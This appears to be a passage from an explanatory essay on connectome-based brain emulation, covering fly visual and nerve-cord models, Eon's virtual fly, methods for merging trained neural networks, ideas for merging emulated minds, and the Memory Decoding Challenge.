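*W* is one number for the whole brain. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) uses machine learning to fit many more numbers. Its model covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

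They fixed the wiring and gave each connection the strength

*w*ᵢⱼ = *α* · *s* · *A*ᵢⱼ

where *A*ᵢⱼ is again the number of synapses and *s* is the sign. The factor *α*, the strength of one synapse, is the same for every connection between the same two types of neuron but can differ for other pairs of types. Each type also has its own resting voltage and time constant. This leaves 734 unknown numbers. Without the map, the researchers would have had to estimate well over a million.

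They found the 734 numbers by training the network to estimate how each part of the image was moving in video clips from Sintel, a computer-animated film. A second, smaller network read the estimate from the simulated neurons. It received only their activity at the current instant, so it couldn't detect motion on its own. The training used no recordings from a fly's brain.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points, then compared the ten that did the task best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The typical prediction across the ten models was right for all 32 types of neuron whose preference biologists had established. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect motion.

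Accurate predictions required both the detailed wiring and the training. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted whether neurons prefer light or dark, but they poorly predicted which direction of motion T4 and T5 neurons prefer. Trained models predicted activity poorly when their wiring specified only which types of neuron connect, without details for individual cells.

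Even together, the full map and the training did not determine how every neuron would respond. T4c, a type of neuron, responds to upward motion in real flies. It did the same in some of the 50 models, but in others it preferred downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. All the models had identical wiring, and the three groups performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.30, 5.32 and 5.36. The correct group had the lowest error, but its lead over the downward group was less than half a percent, which would be a weak basis for choosing between opposite accounts of how a neuron works. A recording from one T4c neuron would show which account is right. Selecting the models with the right response in T4c also gave the right responses in two of the neurons that feed it.

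Lappalainen and colleagues tested when the method is likely to succeed by using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network like a brain, keeping its map and retraining the missing numbers. When neurons had only 10 percent of the possible connections, the retrained network's activity closely matched the original's, with a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80 percent, the correlation fell to 0.38. If the map also included rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the network was. Brains are sparsely connected, which favours the method, but the experiment also shows that decent measurements of connection strength would help considerably.

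This model could not contain an individual fly's memories. The researchers assembled a small piece of wiring from two separate datasets and repeated it 721 times to cover the field of view. Repetition makes sense for an eye, whose parts are very regular, but it removes whatever was particular to one fly.

### A body for the brain

Neither model could move. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to build brain emulations, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off itself, and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

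Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly built by combining earlier work. The brain is essentially Shiu and colleagues' model (Shiu now leads Eon's engineering), with input from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model and uses a few of its outputs to move the body. The movement then changes what the fly senses.

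The weak point is how the simulated brain controls the body. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, but Eon reads only a handful. Two of them steer and another sets forward speed. The team set by hand how much each one affects movement. Ready-made controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then compute the leg movements. Eon's engineers compare this to predicting a car's motion from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. They also describe the visual activity in the video as somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

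Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the body model could already walk and groom. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command into leg movements, and Eon's model has none of them. The whole brain could be replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk, and the video would look much the same. Signals from the simulated brain's sugar and dust circuits did select the behaviour, but the controllers produced most of the walking that viewers saw.

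Andregg defended the claim by saying that uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope replies that the 2024 brain model and any other model that uses anatomical data would then count as partial uploads, and the word "upload" would lose its meaning. Eon's technical account is more cautious than its chief executive's announcement. In it, Eon acknowledges that plasticity, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

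### The digital sphinx

A few weeks later, in a preprint, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that its simulated nervous system works like a real fly's. They connected a virtual fly's body to a simulated nervous system from the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, and called the result a digital sphinx. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the body sent sensory signals to the worm's network, and an artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The group trained this artificial network by deep reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a network for doing well and adjusts it over many attempts, and the sphinx learned to walk convincingly.

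The worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs, so the skill must have come from the training. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who was not involved, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons produce activity varied enough for deep learning to turn into leg movements. He concludes that anyone who claims a connectome produces some behaviour should check whether a randomly connected network could do the same.

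Srinivas Turaga, who led the visual-system study with Jakob Macke, made a similar criticism of Eon's fly, saying that any random network connected to the body in that way might have walked. Shiu partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

A virtual fly can also move realistically without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks, flies and steers by sight, controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network trained to copy the movements of real flies.

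The sphinx isn't evidence against every model built from a wiring diagram. Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model had no trained component that could have compensated for wrong wiring, and it almost always stopped working when they shuffled its connection strengths. Lappalainen and colleagues did train their model, but they judged it by whether its individual neurons matched recordings not used in training, rather than by whether it could detect motion. Wrong wiring would have shown up in both sets of results, but it might not have in Eon's video.

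### Maps that include the nerve cord

To replace the ready-made controllers, a modeller needs a map of the nerve cord joined to the brain. Two such maps came out in 2026. The first was made by a team led by Harvard Medical School and Princeton University, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the second on 3 September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). It covers about 166,700 neurons from one male fly and took 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

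The researchers made the male map freely available, and within days programmers had connected it to video games and other applications. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) lists simulated flies that played Doom and Minecraft, parked a car and traded Bitcoin. One appeared to play Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music.

Mineault looked for the source code behind these demonstrations and found that most didn't run from sensation through the connectome to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator acknowledged that the fly had been trained too heavily on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects added a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or used training to change the strengths of the connectome's connections. Mineault enjoyed them, but he considers the connectome "beside the point" in these cases.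 They have the same problem as the sphinx, and they also lack the control experiment.

One hobby project does close the loop without training the brain. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of the whole male map that uses Shiu and colleagues' settings for every neuron. A webcam supplies vision, and the simulated leg motor neurons on each side control the speed of a small walking machine, but its linkages produce the steps. The machine's motion sensors feed back into the fly's sense of balance. On a consumer graphics card, the simulation runs about one and a half times as fast as a real fly's brain. The settings come from a model that researchers had tested on feeding and grooming in a different fly's brain, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be right for legs. The project is better evidence that a fly simulation can now run on consumer hardware than that the simulation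 is accurate.

The most informative work on the nerve cord is *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the source of the walking rhythm in the wiring itself. The team, including John Tuthill from the sphinx work, simulated nerve cord maps and activated the descending neurons to see which made the leg motor neurons fire rhythmically. DNg100 had the strongest effect, and biologists already knew it could make a fly walk. The team then cut the simulation down to a minimal circuit that still produced the rhythm, made up of one inhibitory and two excitatory neurons. These simulated neurons correspond to real ones, so other researchers can look for the same three cells in a fly and switch them off.

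In November, at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Washington, Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a model that joins a map of the fly's nerve cord to a detailed virtual body. According to a Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), McGill's team connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. They also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors that send signals back. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons became active in a pattern like the one in living flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

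McGill also worked on the visual-system model, and the new work extends its approach of combining a wiring map with machine learning. The comparison with living flies therefore matters more than the walking, since the sphinx could also walk. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who helped build the fly connectome, called the approach very promising and said she looked forward to trying the model once the team releases it.

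### Why nobody has emulated the worm

No model of the worm reproduces its full range of behavior. One would expect the worm to be simulated before the fly, because its wiring diagram dates from 1986 and the fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons.

Part of the reason is that the standard equation fits the worm's nervous system poorly. In most of its neurons, voltage and transmitter release vary smoothly instead of in spikes, so a model has to specify how each neuron's output depends on its voltage. Many of the neurons also have direct electrical connections, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong these are.

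A larger problem is that many of the worm's signals don't travel along the mapped connections. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments that measured how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system and found that anatomy alone predicted it poorly. Much of the mismatch seems to come from chemicals that neurons release into the surrounding fluid, which can reach cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. Which neurons respond depends on the receptors they make, which electron microscopy doesn't show. These chemicals can also change how a circuit works, so the same wiring may produce different behaviour in a hungry worm and a fed one.

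The worm's small size can be a disadvantage. In the fly's visual system, each of the 64 cell types has about 700 neurons on average, and the modellers could assume that all neurons of one type share the same properties. The worm's 302 neurons belong to 118 classes, with fewer than three neurons per class on average, so setting the unknown values by type simplifies the problem much less. Errors are also less likely to cancel out, because a single worm neuron may do a job that hundreds share in a larger brain.

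Recordings of neural activity could supply what the wiring diagram lacks. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* mentions models of the whole worm brain that combine the anatomy with recorded activity. But recordings of normal activity can mislead. If neurons A and B always become active together, A may be driving B, or something unrecorded may be driving both. A researcher can tell the difference by stimulating A and seeing whether B responds, but would have to do this for a great many pairs, in animals whose internal state keeps changing.

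The worm simulations suggest that much of the work of emulating a brain remains after its wiring has been completely mapped. Emulation may still be possible, because biologists can in principle measure all the properties missing from the map. The fly results also suggest that some circuits depend much less on these properties than others do.

### Innate circuits and learned memories

The table separates what each model took from a map from what its makers supplied in other ways.

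| Model | From a connectome | From elsewhere | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | Which neurons connect, and with how many synapses | One fitted constant; standard values for all neurons; predicted signs | Responses in the feeding and grooming circuits |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | The same, for one repeated piece of the visual system | 734 numbers from training on motion detection; signs from gene activity | Responses of visual neurons |
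| Eon Systems | The brain model of Shiu and colleagues | Hand-chosen links to the body; trained controllers for the legs | Choosing when to walk, groom or feed |
| Digital sphinx | A worm's wiring | A trained network that controls a fly's legs | Walking, which no worm does |
| Pugliese and colleagues | The nerve cord's wiring | A rule for how the neurons behave | A walking rhythm |
| McGill's movement model | The nerve cord's wiring | A body model; machine learning | Walking, and activity related to turning |

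All the real fly behaviours in the last column are innate, so these successes show only that a map captures wiring shared across the species. Mineault notes that wiring drives function in flies, while much of the function of the mammalian cortex comes from learning. Equally good results from a mouse's cortex would be harder to get, but they would be better evidence that a map can capture what an animal has learned.

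No model has yet reproduced a memory that the scanned animal had learned. Nobody trained any of these flies on a known task before killing them, so there is no specific memory to look for. The models also have no way to express a memory stored only as a change in synaptic strength. In Shiu and colleagues' equation, 20 excitatory synapses have a combined strength of 5.5 millivolts whatever the fly has experienced, so learning could affect the model only if it had changed the number of synapses. If training a fly to associate an odour with a shock had halved the strength of those synapses without removing any, the model would respond to the odour as if the fly had never been trained.

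Training the missing numbers lets a model capture differences in synapse strength between types of neuron, but not between neurons of the same type. The Kenyon cells that respond to a frightening odour and those that respond to a harmless one can belong to the same type, and would then get the same value for *α*. A modeller could instead give every synapse its own adjustable strength and train the model until it avoided the right odour. But the model would then have learned which odour to avoid from the modeller, and a model built from an untrained fly could learn the same thing.

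## Whether the knowledge of two networks can be merged

Suppose modellers had working copies of two flies, each trained to avoid a different odour. To make one fly that avoids both, they would have to combine the two sets of synaptic strengths. No one has such copies, but AI researchers have been combining trained networks for years, and their results help predict when merging would work for brains.

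### Networks with a common start

Hinton's identical digital copies pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. This works because of how networks train. A network's loss measures how badly it performs, and each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If two copies with the same weights *θ* each take one step on different data, their changes are

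*Δ*₁ = −*η*∇*L*₁(*θ*) and *Δ*₂ = −*η*∇*L*₂(*θ*)

where *L* is the loss on each copy's data, *η* is the size of the step and ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. The average of the two changes is

½(*Δ*₁ + *Δ*₂) = −*η*∇[½(*L*₁ + *L*₂)](*θ*)

which is exactly the step that a single network would have taken if it had seen both sets of data.

After many separate steps the equation no longer holds exactly, because the copies' weights have drifted apart, but in practice the copies can drift a long way and still be merged. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers trained one network part of the way, then let two copies finish training separately. In almost every case, any mixture of the two sets of final weights still performed well. Much of the research on merging therefore deals with models that engineers have adapted from the same trained model.

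Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network that performs poorly, even if both learned the same task from the same data. Which unit ends up with which function is partly a matter of chance, so unit 17 in one network may do what unit 402 does in the other.

### Two networks that cancel out

A small example shows how bad the result can be. Network A has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The first hidden unit copies the first input, the second copies the second, and the output subtracts one from the other. Network B computes the same function with its hidden units in the opposite order. The table shows what each network does with the inputs 5 and 3.

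| Network | Input weights of the two hidden units | Output weights | Hidden activity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 5, 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 3, 5 | 2 |
| Average of A and B | (½, ½) and (½, ½) | (0, 0) | 4, 4 | 0 |
| B with its units reordered | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 5, 3 | 2 |
| Average of A and reordered B | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 5, 3 | 2 |

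The plain average of A and B has output weights of zero, so it outputs zero for every input, although A and B are both always correct. Swapping B's hidden units, along with the weights attached to them, doesn't change B's outputs. It does make B's weights identical to A's, so the average of the two is then correct too.

A network with two hidden units has only two orderings to try. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings, compared with about 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

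### Matching the units before averaging

Nobody can try all the orderings, so researchers look for a good one indirectly. Ainsworth and colleagues tested three methods. The first gives both networks the same inputs and pairs the units that respond most alike. The second uses no data and pairs units with similar weights, working through the layers repeatedly until the match stops improving, which takes seconds to minutes. The third learns an ordering by training, and it gave slightly better results but required much more computation.

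The researchers judged the results by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the average of the two original networks as one set of weights gradually turns into the other. A barrier of zero means that merging does no harm. All three methods reached zero for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Weight matching also reached zero for large image classifiers called ResNets, if they were wide enough, meaning that each layer had many units. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, weight matching cut the barrier by 67 percent. Narrow networks still merged badly. The methods might have missed a better ordering, or reordering might not be enough to line up two narrow networks.

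Merging more than two networks adds another difficulty. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the original procedure matches each network to the average of all the others, and that this average may be as useless as the one in the table. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one network remains.

Recent work has extended matching to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Reordering is not the only way to change a transformer's weights without changing its output. For example, one layer can multiply a signal by a matrix and the next can multiply it by the inverse. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used training to find the changes of this kind to both networks that made their mixtures perform best.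 For two language models from the Pythia family with a billion weights each, the barrier was 4.60 with plain averaging, 4.75 with weight matching and 0.23 with their method. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, another language model of about that size, so scale alone doesn't determine whether two models will merge. The method requires both models to have compatible designs and to split text into the same units.

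### Combining different knowledge

Low barriers between networks that learned the same thing show that merging networks doesn't have to destroy their knowledge. Merging the knowledge of the two flies is a harder problem, because each knows something the other doesn't.

Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on the same 100 categories of image, but gave each one mostly examples from a different half of the categories. The merged network had a lower loss on the full set than either original network, but not a higher accuracy. It did worse than running both networks and combining their answers.

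Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, went further by giving up on pairing similar units. Networks trained on different data may not have many similar units to pair. Instead, they looked for an ordering that keeps the two networks out of each other's way, and then added the weights. If *W* is a network's weights at some layer and *a* is the activity arriving there, the sum of networks A and B computes

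(*W*ᴬ + *W*ᴮ)(*a*ᴬ + *a*ᴮ) = *W*ᴬ*a*ᴬ + *W*ᴮ*a*ᴮ + *W*ᴬ*a*ᴮ + *W*ᴮ*a*ᴬ

The first two terms on the right are what each network would have computed alone. The last two are interference, and the ordering is chosen to minimize them. If the interference is zero at every layer, and each unit's response to the sum of two inputs is the sum of its responses to each, the merged network's output is the sum of the two original networks' outputs.

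In one test, researchers merged two ResNets that had each learned five of the ten categories in a standard set of images. The merged network was right 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for an existing method that pairs similar units and 79.5 percent for running both original networks and averaging their outputs. Ordinary weight matching did worse than averaging the weights without matching.

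The task was made easier by keeping only five outputs in the merged network. One output stood for both "aeroplane" and "dog", so the network never had to tell these apart. The ResNets were also 16 times the standard width, which helps because it leaves room for two sets of signals to pass without interfering. In earlier work, Ito and colleagues found that extremely wide networks can be merged without any reordering. At the extreme, an engineer could put two networks side by side in one program with no connections between them. This would preserve all the knowledge in each network, but neither could use the other's.

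### How much two brains differ

Matching would be easiest in the worm *C. elegans*, because biologists can identify the same neurons in every animal, but the wiring between those neurons still varies. *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2021) mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms, raised in the same conditions, at ages from hatching to adulthood. About 43 percent of the connections varied from worm to worm with no consistent relation to age, but these were mostly weak and contained only 16 percent of the synapses. In adults, a variable connection had 1.4 synapses on average, compared with 6.6 for a stable one.

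Averaging two adult worms' connection matrices would make anatomical sense, because each row and column refers to the same cell in both. But it would also halve the strength of any connection that only one worm had, including any formed by learning.

In flies, the correspondence holds for types of neuron more than for single cells. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the preprint that introduced the male fly's map, matched 97.5 percent of its neurons to a type found in earlier maps. But when Schlegel and colleagues compared two female flies, one type in three had a different number of cells in each. They found 53 percent of the first fly's connections between types in the second. Connections with 30 synapses in the first fly had 29 on average in the second, but a quarter had fewer than 13.

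The left and right halves of one fly's brain shared only about 60 percent of their connections, although both halves have the same genes and have had much the same experience. So learning probably accounts for little of the variation between flies, and anyone merging two flies' brains would have to separate the few differences due to learning from the many due to chance.

### The same memory on different cells

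The problem is worst in the mushroom body, because odour channels connect to Kenyon cells largely at random. *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* reports that the channels themselves have much the same wiring and responses in every fly. But *Shedding Light on Inter-Individual Variability of Olfactory Circuits in Drosophila* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded from a group of 23 Kenyon cells that they could label in every fly, and found that the responses to odours differed between individuals.

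A rough calculation shows how rarely two flies would have equivalent cells. If each Kenyon cell picks 6 of 50 channels at random, it has

50! / (6! × 44!) ≈ 15.9 million

possible combinations. Two flies with 2,000 Kenyon cells each form 4 million pairs of cells, so the expected number of exact matches is 4 ÷ 15.9, or about 0.25. Most pairs of flies would have none. The real choices aren't completely random, since channels for food odours meet on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict, according to *Drosophila olfaction*. That would produce more partial matches. But the flies can differ in other ways too. In Schlegel and colleagues' comparison, the most variable type of Kenyon cell sampled nearly nine channels on average in one fly and fewer than six in the other.

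The reordering that made the average of networks A and B work would fail here, because one fly's Kenyon cells have no counterparts in the other. The memory could still be transferred another way, because the Kenyon cells' input channels and output neurons do correspond between flies. A programmer could present fly A's odour to the copy of fly B, note which Kenyon cells respond, and weaken their synapses onto the right output neurons. This would probably work if the copy was accurate, but it requires knowing what fly A had learned, which makes it closer to teaching fly B than to merging the two networks.

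### Translating activity between human brains

Human brains also differ too much for anyone to pair their neurons, but neuroscientists can match their activity statistically. In a technique called hyperalignment, two people watch the same film in a scanner that measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue. Let *X* be a table of one person's activity, with a row for each moment of the film and a column for each block. The researchers look for a rotation *R* that makes

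*X*ᴮ*R* ≈ *X*ᴬ

A rotation here replaces each block's activity with a weighted mixture of the activity in all the blocks, without changing how similar any two moments are. When person B later looks at a new picture, applying *R* to B's activity gives an estimate of the pattern that the same picture would produce in person A.

This makes *R* something like a dictionary. Suppose B once had dinner with the star of the film and A has never met her. The rotation can translate B's response to her face into A's pattern for the same face. It could also express B's memory of the dinner as a pattern in A's blocks, but A's synapses would be unchanged and A would not remember the dinner. Because a rotation is reversible, it also adds no information to what was already in B's brain activity. Each block contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the blocks are far too coarse to show which synapses to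 change.

In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people's brains overlap enormously, though differences in their connections can hide this. He compares them to two artificial networks that have no weights in common but may turn out to be almost the same after the right reordering. This is a good argument that a model of human brains in general could fill many gaps in a scan of one person. It helps less with merging, which is only worth doing for knowledge that two people don't share.

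### Averaging two different people

An emulation is a network, so renumbering its neurons doesn't change what it does. A plain average of two people's emulations would fail for the same reason as the average of A and B.

The successes of matching don't carry over so easily to brains. In the experiments above, the networks in each pair had the same number of units and the same possible connections. Two people's brains have different numbers of neurons, and most pairs of neurons in a brain aren't connected. An average could be faithful to both people only if their neurons had counterparts, and evidence from the fly suggests that neurons in the circuits that store memories may not have them.

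Adding two emulations without interference, as Ito and colleagues did with classifiers, avoids the need for counterparts but would require a network with enough spare capacity for both. The sum of two classifiers' outputs makes sense because the outputs are answers to the same question, but two people often want to do different things. If one emulation sent a command to turn left and the other a command to turn right, the sum might move the body straight ahead or not at all.

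Sotala and Valpola's *Coalescing Minds* (2012), a paper on joining brains and emulations, suggests copying only part of a digital brain, to pass on memories and skills without the owner's desires. It leaves open how far anyone could separate memories and skills from desires. The lack of matching cells would be a problem here too.

### Reconciling two copies of one person

Two copies of the same emulation start with identical neurons and synapses, so they need no matching. If *W*₀ is the set of strengths they had when they separated, a program could merge them by adding what each has learned since:

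*W* = *W*₀ + *Δ*₁ + *Δ*₂

When the copies have learned different things, adding their synaptic changes is better than averaging them, because an average would make each new memory half as strong. If two copies of one fly learn to fear different odours, and each odour activates a random 100 of the 2,000 Kenyon cells, the two sets will share only about five cells. Nearly all the changes would be at different synapses, so the merged fly should avoid both odours. The results with networks that branch from a common ancestor make this a reasonable prediction, though no one has tested it on an emulation.

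Copies that learn opposite lessons are harder to merge. If one fly finds an odour dangerous and the other finds it rewarding, the changes might cancel out and leave the merged fly indifferent. If one copy of a person came to trust a colleague whom the other had caught lying, adding their synaptic changes together would not show which copy was right. Human memories may also share many more cells than two odours do, and the longer the copies live apart, the more often their changes will conflict. The blog post *Virtual afterlives will transform humanity* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2013) suggests that copies might need to synchronise their memories regularly, or they could become so different that they wanted "a divorce of sorts".

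Sotala and Valpola propose avoiding the problem by running several trains of thought at once on a single set of synaptic strengths, so that whatever one learned would immediately be available to the others. They think an ordinary brain can't do this, because the activity of one train of thought would disrupt another. Software could keep the activity separate while combining the synaptic changes, much as Hinton's copies do. It would still need a rule for cases where two trains of thought produce opposite changes to the same synapse.

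### Linking two running emulations

Sotala and Valpola's main proposal is to connect two brains and leave each one's memories where they are. They base the idea on the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million fibres between the two halves of a human brain. When surgeons cut it, each half seems to have its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola infer that connecting two brains would produce one mind with access to both sets of memories. They think joining the brains would take at least millions of connections, while the electrode arrays of the time had about a hundred. If both brains were emulations on one computer, adding a connection between them would be no different in principle from adding one within a single brain.

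They also argue that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could learn to use such a link. When experimenters redirected signals from the eyes of young animals to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part developed visual responses. Blind people can learn to perceive objects with a device that turns images into touches on the tongue. In both cases, the brain made sense of signals that it hadn't evolved to receive in that form.

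This evidence supports the idea that two brains could merge slowly. The two halves of one brain learn to interpret each other's signals as they develop together, but the brains of two strangers have had no chance to do this. Sotala and Valpola accept that a new connection would be meaningless until both sides had learned to interpret it, and they expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years. Adult brains are also less adaptable than young ones, although programmers might be able to make an emulation's synapses more changeable.

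Linking two brains could have large benefits. An economist linked to a physicist might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Two people who could inspect each other's motives might also find it easier to cooperate.

But a link exposes everything, including secrets that other people have confided. Someone could build a flawed or dishonest mind to sabotage a group it joined. Even willing partners might find that they agree less than they thought, as when two communists link up and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that nobody knows what kind of merging process would leave the result sane. They note that emulations have the advantage of letting researchers try different methods on copies and delete the failures, provided that the people copied had agreed to this.

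A link also gives access to knowledge without necessarily moving it. If someone cut the link, the economist would lose access to the physicist's memories, except for whatever the economist's own synapses had recorded while the two were connected.

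## How connectome copying would be tested

The first part of connectome copying is working out, from a map of an animal's brain, something the animal had learned. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group founded by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 to the first team to decode "a 'non-trivial' memory from a static map of synaptic connectivity". The winners won't need to run a model of the brain.

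### The Memory Decoding Challenge

Hayworth is also president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes preserving dying people's brains in the hope that later technology could revive them. A win would help that cause. Zeleznikow-Johnston accepts in *The Memory Decoding Challenge* that failure after long and determined effort would count against it.

The organisers have not yet fixed what "non-trivial" means, but Zeleznikow-Johnston gives examples. Inferring from large muscles that an animal exercised, or from a scar that it was once injured, would be trivial because these facts reveal little about its behaviour or experience. A particular zebra finch's song would count as non-trivial, as would the route a rat had learned through a maze. A full emulation that reproduced an animal's learned behaviour would also win, but the organisers designed the challenge to be winnable without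 one.

Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025) records five researchers discussing the challenge at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in November 2025. One suggestion was to set a threshold in bits, perhaps ten. Another was a "dinner test", in which a memory counts if friends at a dinner table would accept it as one. A result could meet one of these standards and fail the other. An audience member proposed teaching a fly to stop extending its proboscis for sugar by following the sugar with something bitter. The circuit is only about five synapses long, and the questioner guessed that finding the physical change would take three months. A panellist replied that existing work on flies' odour memories might already count as decoding, but doubted that it would pass the dinner test.

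The kind of brain map the test would need is also unsettled. Hayworth (2019), in *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, hoped to reward teams that decoded a simple memory, such as a mouse's fear of a sound, from images of both the structure and the molecules of a preserved brain. The prize's current wording mentions only synaptic connectivity. If structure alone proves insufficient, Hayworth expects that researchers will be motivated to map the important molecules too.

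His 2019 plan included four smaller awards of $25,000 every year for ten years, but the group has held award rounds in 2019, 2023 and 2025. Holler and colleagues received an award for showing that the strength of a synapse in the cortex rises in proportion to its size, and Choi and colleagues for finding stronger synapses between amygdala cells that shared a fear memory. The 2025 recipients included Sebastian Seung, Srinivas Turaga and Sven Dorkenwald, according to the University of Puerto Rico Institute of Neurobiology's *Institute Research Recognized at Society for Neuroscience 2025* (2025).

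The $100,000 appears to be still unclaimed in early December 2026.

### What stands in the way

At the 2025 discussion, a questioner put the cost of proofreading, which means correcting the software's mistakes by hand, at about $1,000 per neuron. A panellist called proofreading the main bottleneck. People have made more than 10 million manual corrections across several datasets. In the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, 1.5 million corrections have dealt with only about 2 percent of the volume. Another panellist said that the published maps come from images about five years old, and that newer methods could make proofreading up to a hundred times cheaper.

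Even with a perfect map, researchers would still have to distinguish a memory from an ordinary difference between two brains. One panellist wanted them to measure that variation first, by mapping the brains of several mice. Another thought they could skip this step, because a team that repeatedly predicts what animals learned, and is right far more often than chance, has decoded something even if it can't explain every other difference.

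Nobody knows how accurate the map has to be. An audience member mentioned a lecture at the same conference that reported severe memory problems in Alzheimer's disease alongside a loss of only 4 percent of synapses. A panellist feared that current maps contain more errors than that, but said this is hard to check because researchers treat the maps themselves as the truth. Some memories may withstand much greater losses. Carboncopies Foundation's *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* reports that in a 2026 experiment by Lin and colleagues, a hibernation-like state removed about half the synapses in the mouse hippocampus and the memories survived. Which synapses go missing probably matters more than how many. A reconstruction error can also be worse than a missing synapse, because software that joins two neurons by mistake gives one cell another cell's connections.

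A wiring diagram also doesn't show what a neuron responds to, so several panellists preferred circuits close to a sense organ or a muscle, where biologists can work out what the signals mean.

When asked for a date, the panellists guessed two to five years, while Paul Middlebrooks, the moderator, guessed more than 30. The panellists build or use connectomes and may be more hopeful than most neuroscientists, since fewer than half of those surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues thought anyone could read a memory from a static snapshot, even in principle.

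### A finch's song

A male zebra finch learns one song when young and keeps it for life, so the song won't change between the last recording and the scan. Researchers can also easily measure how many syllables the song has, how long each one lasts and how it sounds.

Many neurons in HVC, the song-timing area, send signals to RA, the area that drives the vocal muscles. Each of these neurons fires one short burst at a particular moment in the song, and the textbook theory is that they form a chain.

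In 2009 Seung proposed testing this by mapping HVC and trying to read the sequence from the wiring. If a map of four neurons shows connections from 3 to 1, from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 2, the neurons must fire in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, which can be worked out without recording them. For thousands of neurons, software would search for an ordering that moves nearly all the entries in the connection matrix *A*ᵢⱼ to just below the diagonal, so that each neuron receives input only from those slightly earlier in the song. The theory is wrong if no such ordering exists. Otherwise, the number of links gives the timing. At 10 milliseconds per link, a stretch of 12 links would last 120 milliseconds.

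The order alone would give a rhythm without any notes. To recover the sounds, a team would have to trace the HVC fibres into RA and from there towards the muscles. One panellist imagined a program that turns microscope images of the whole song pathway into an MP3 file, which anyone could compare with a recording of the bird.

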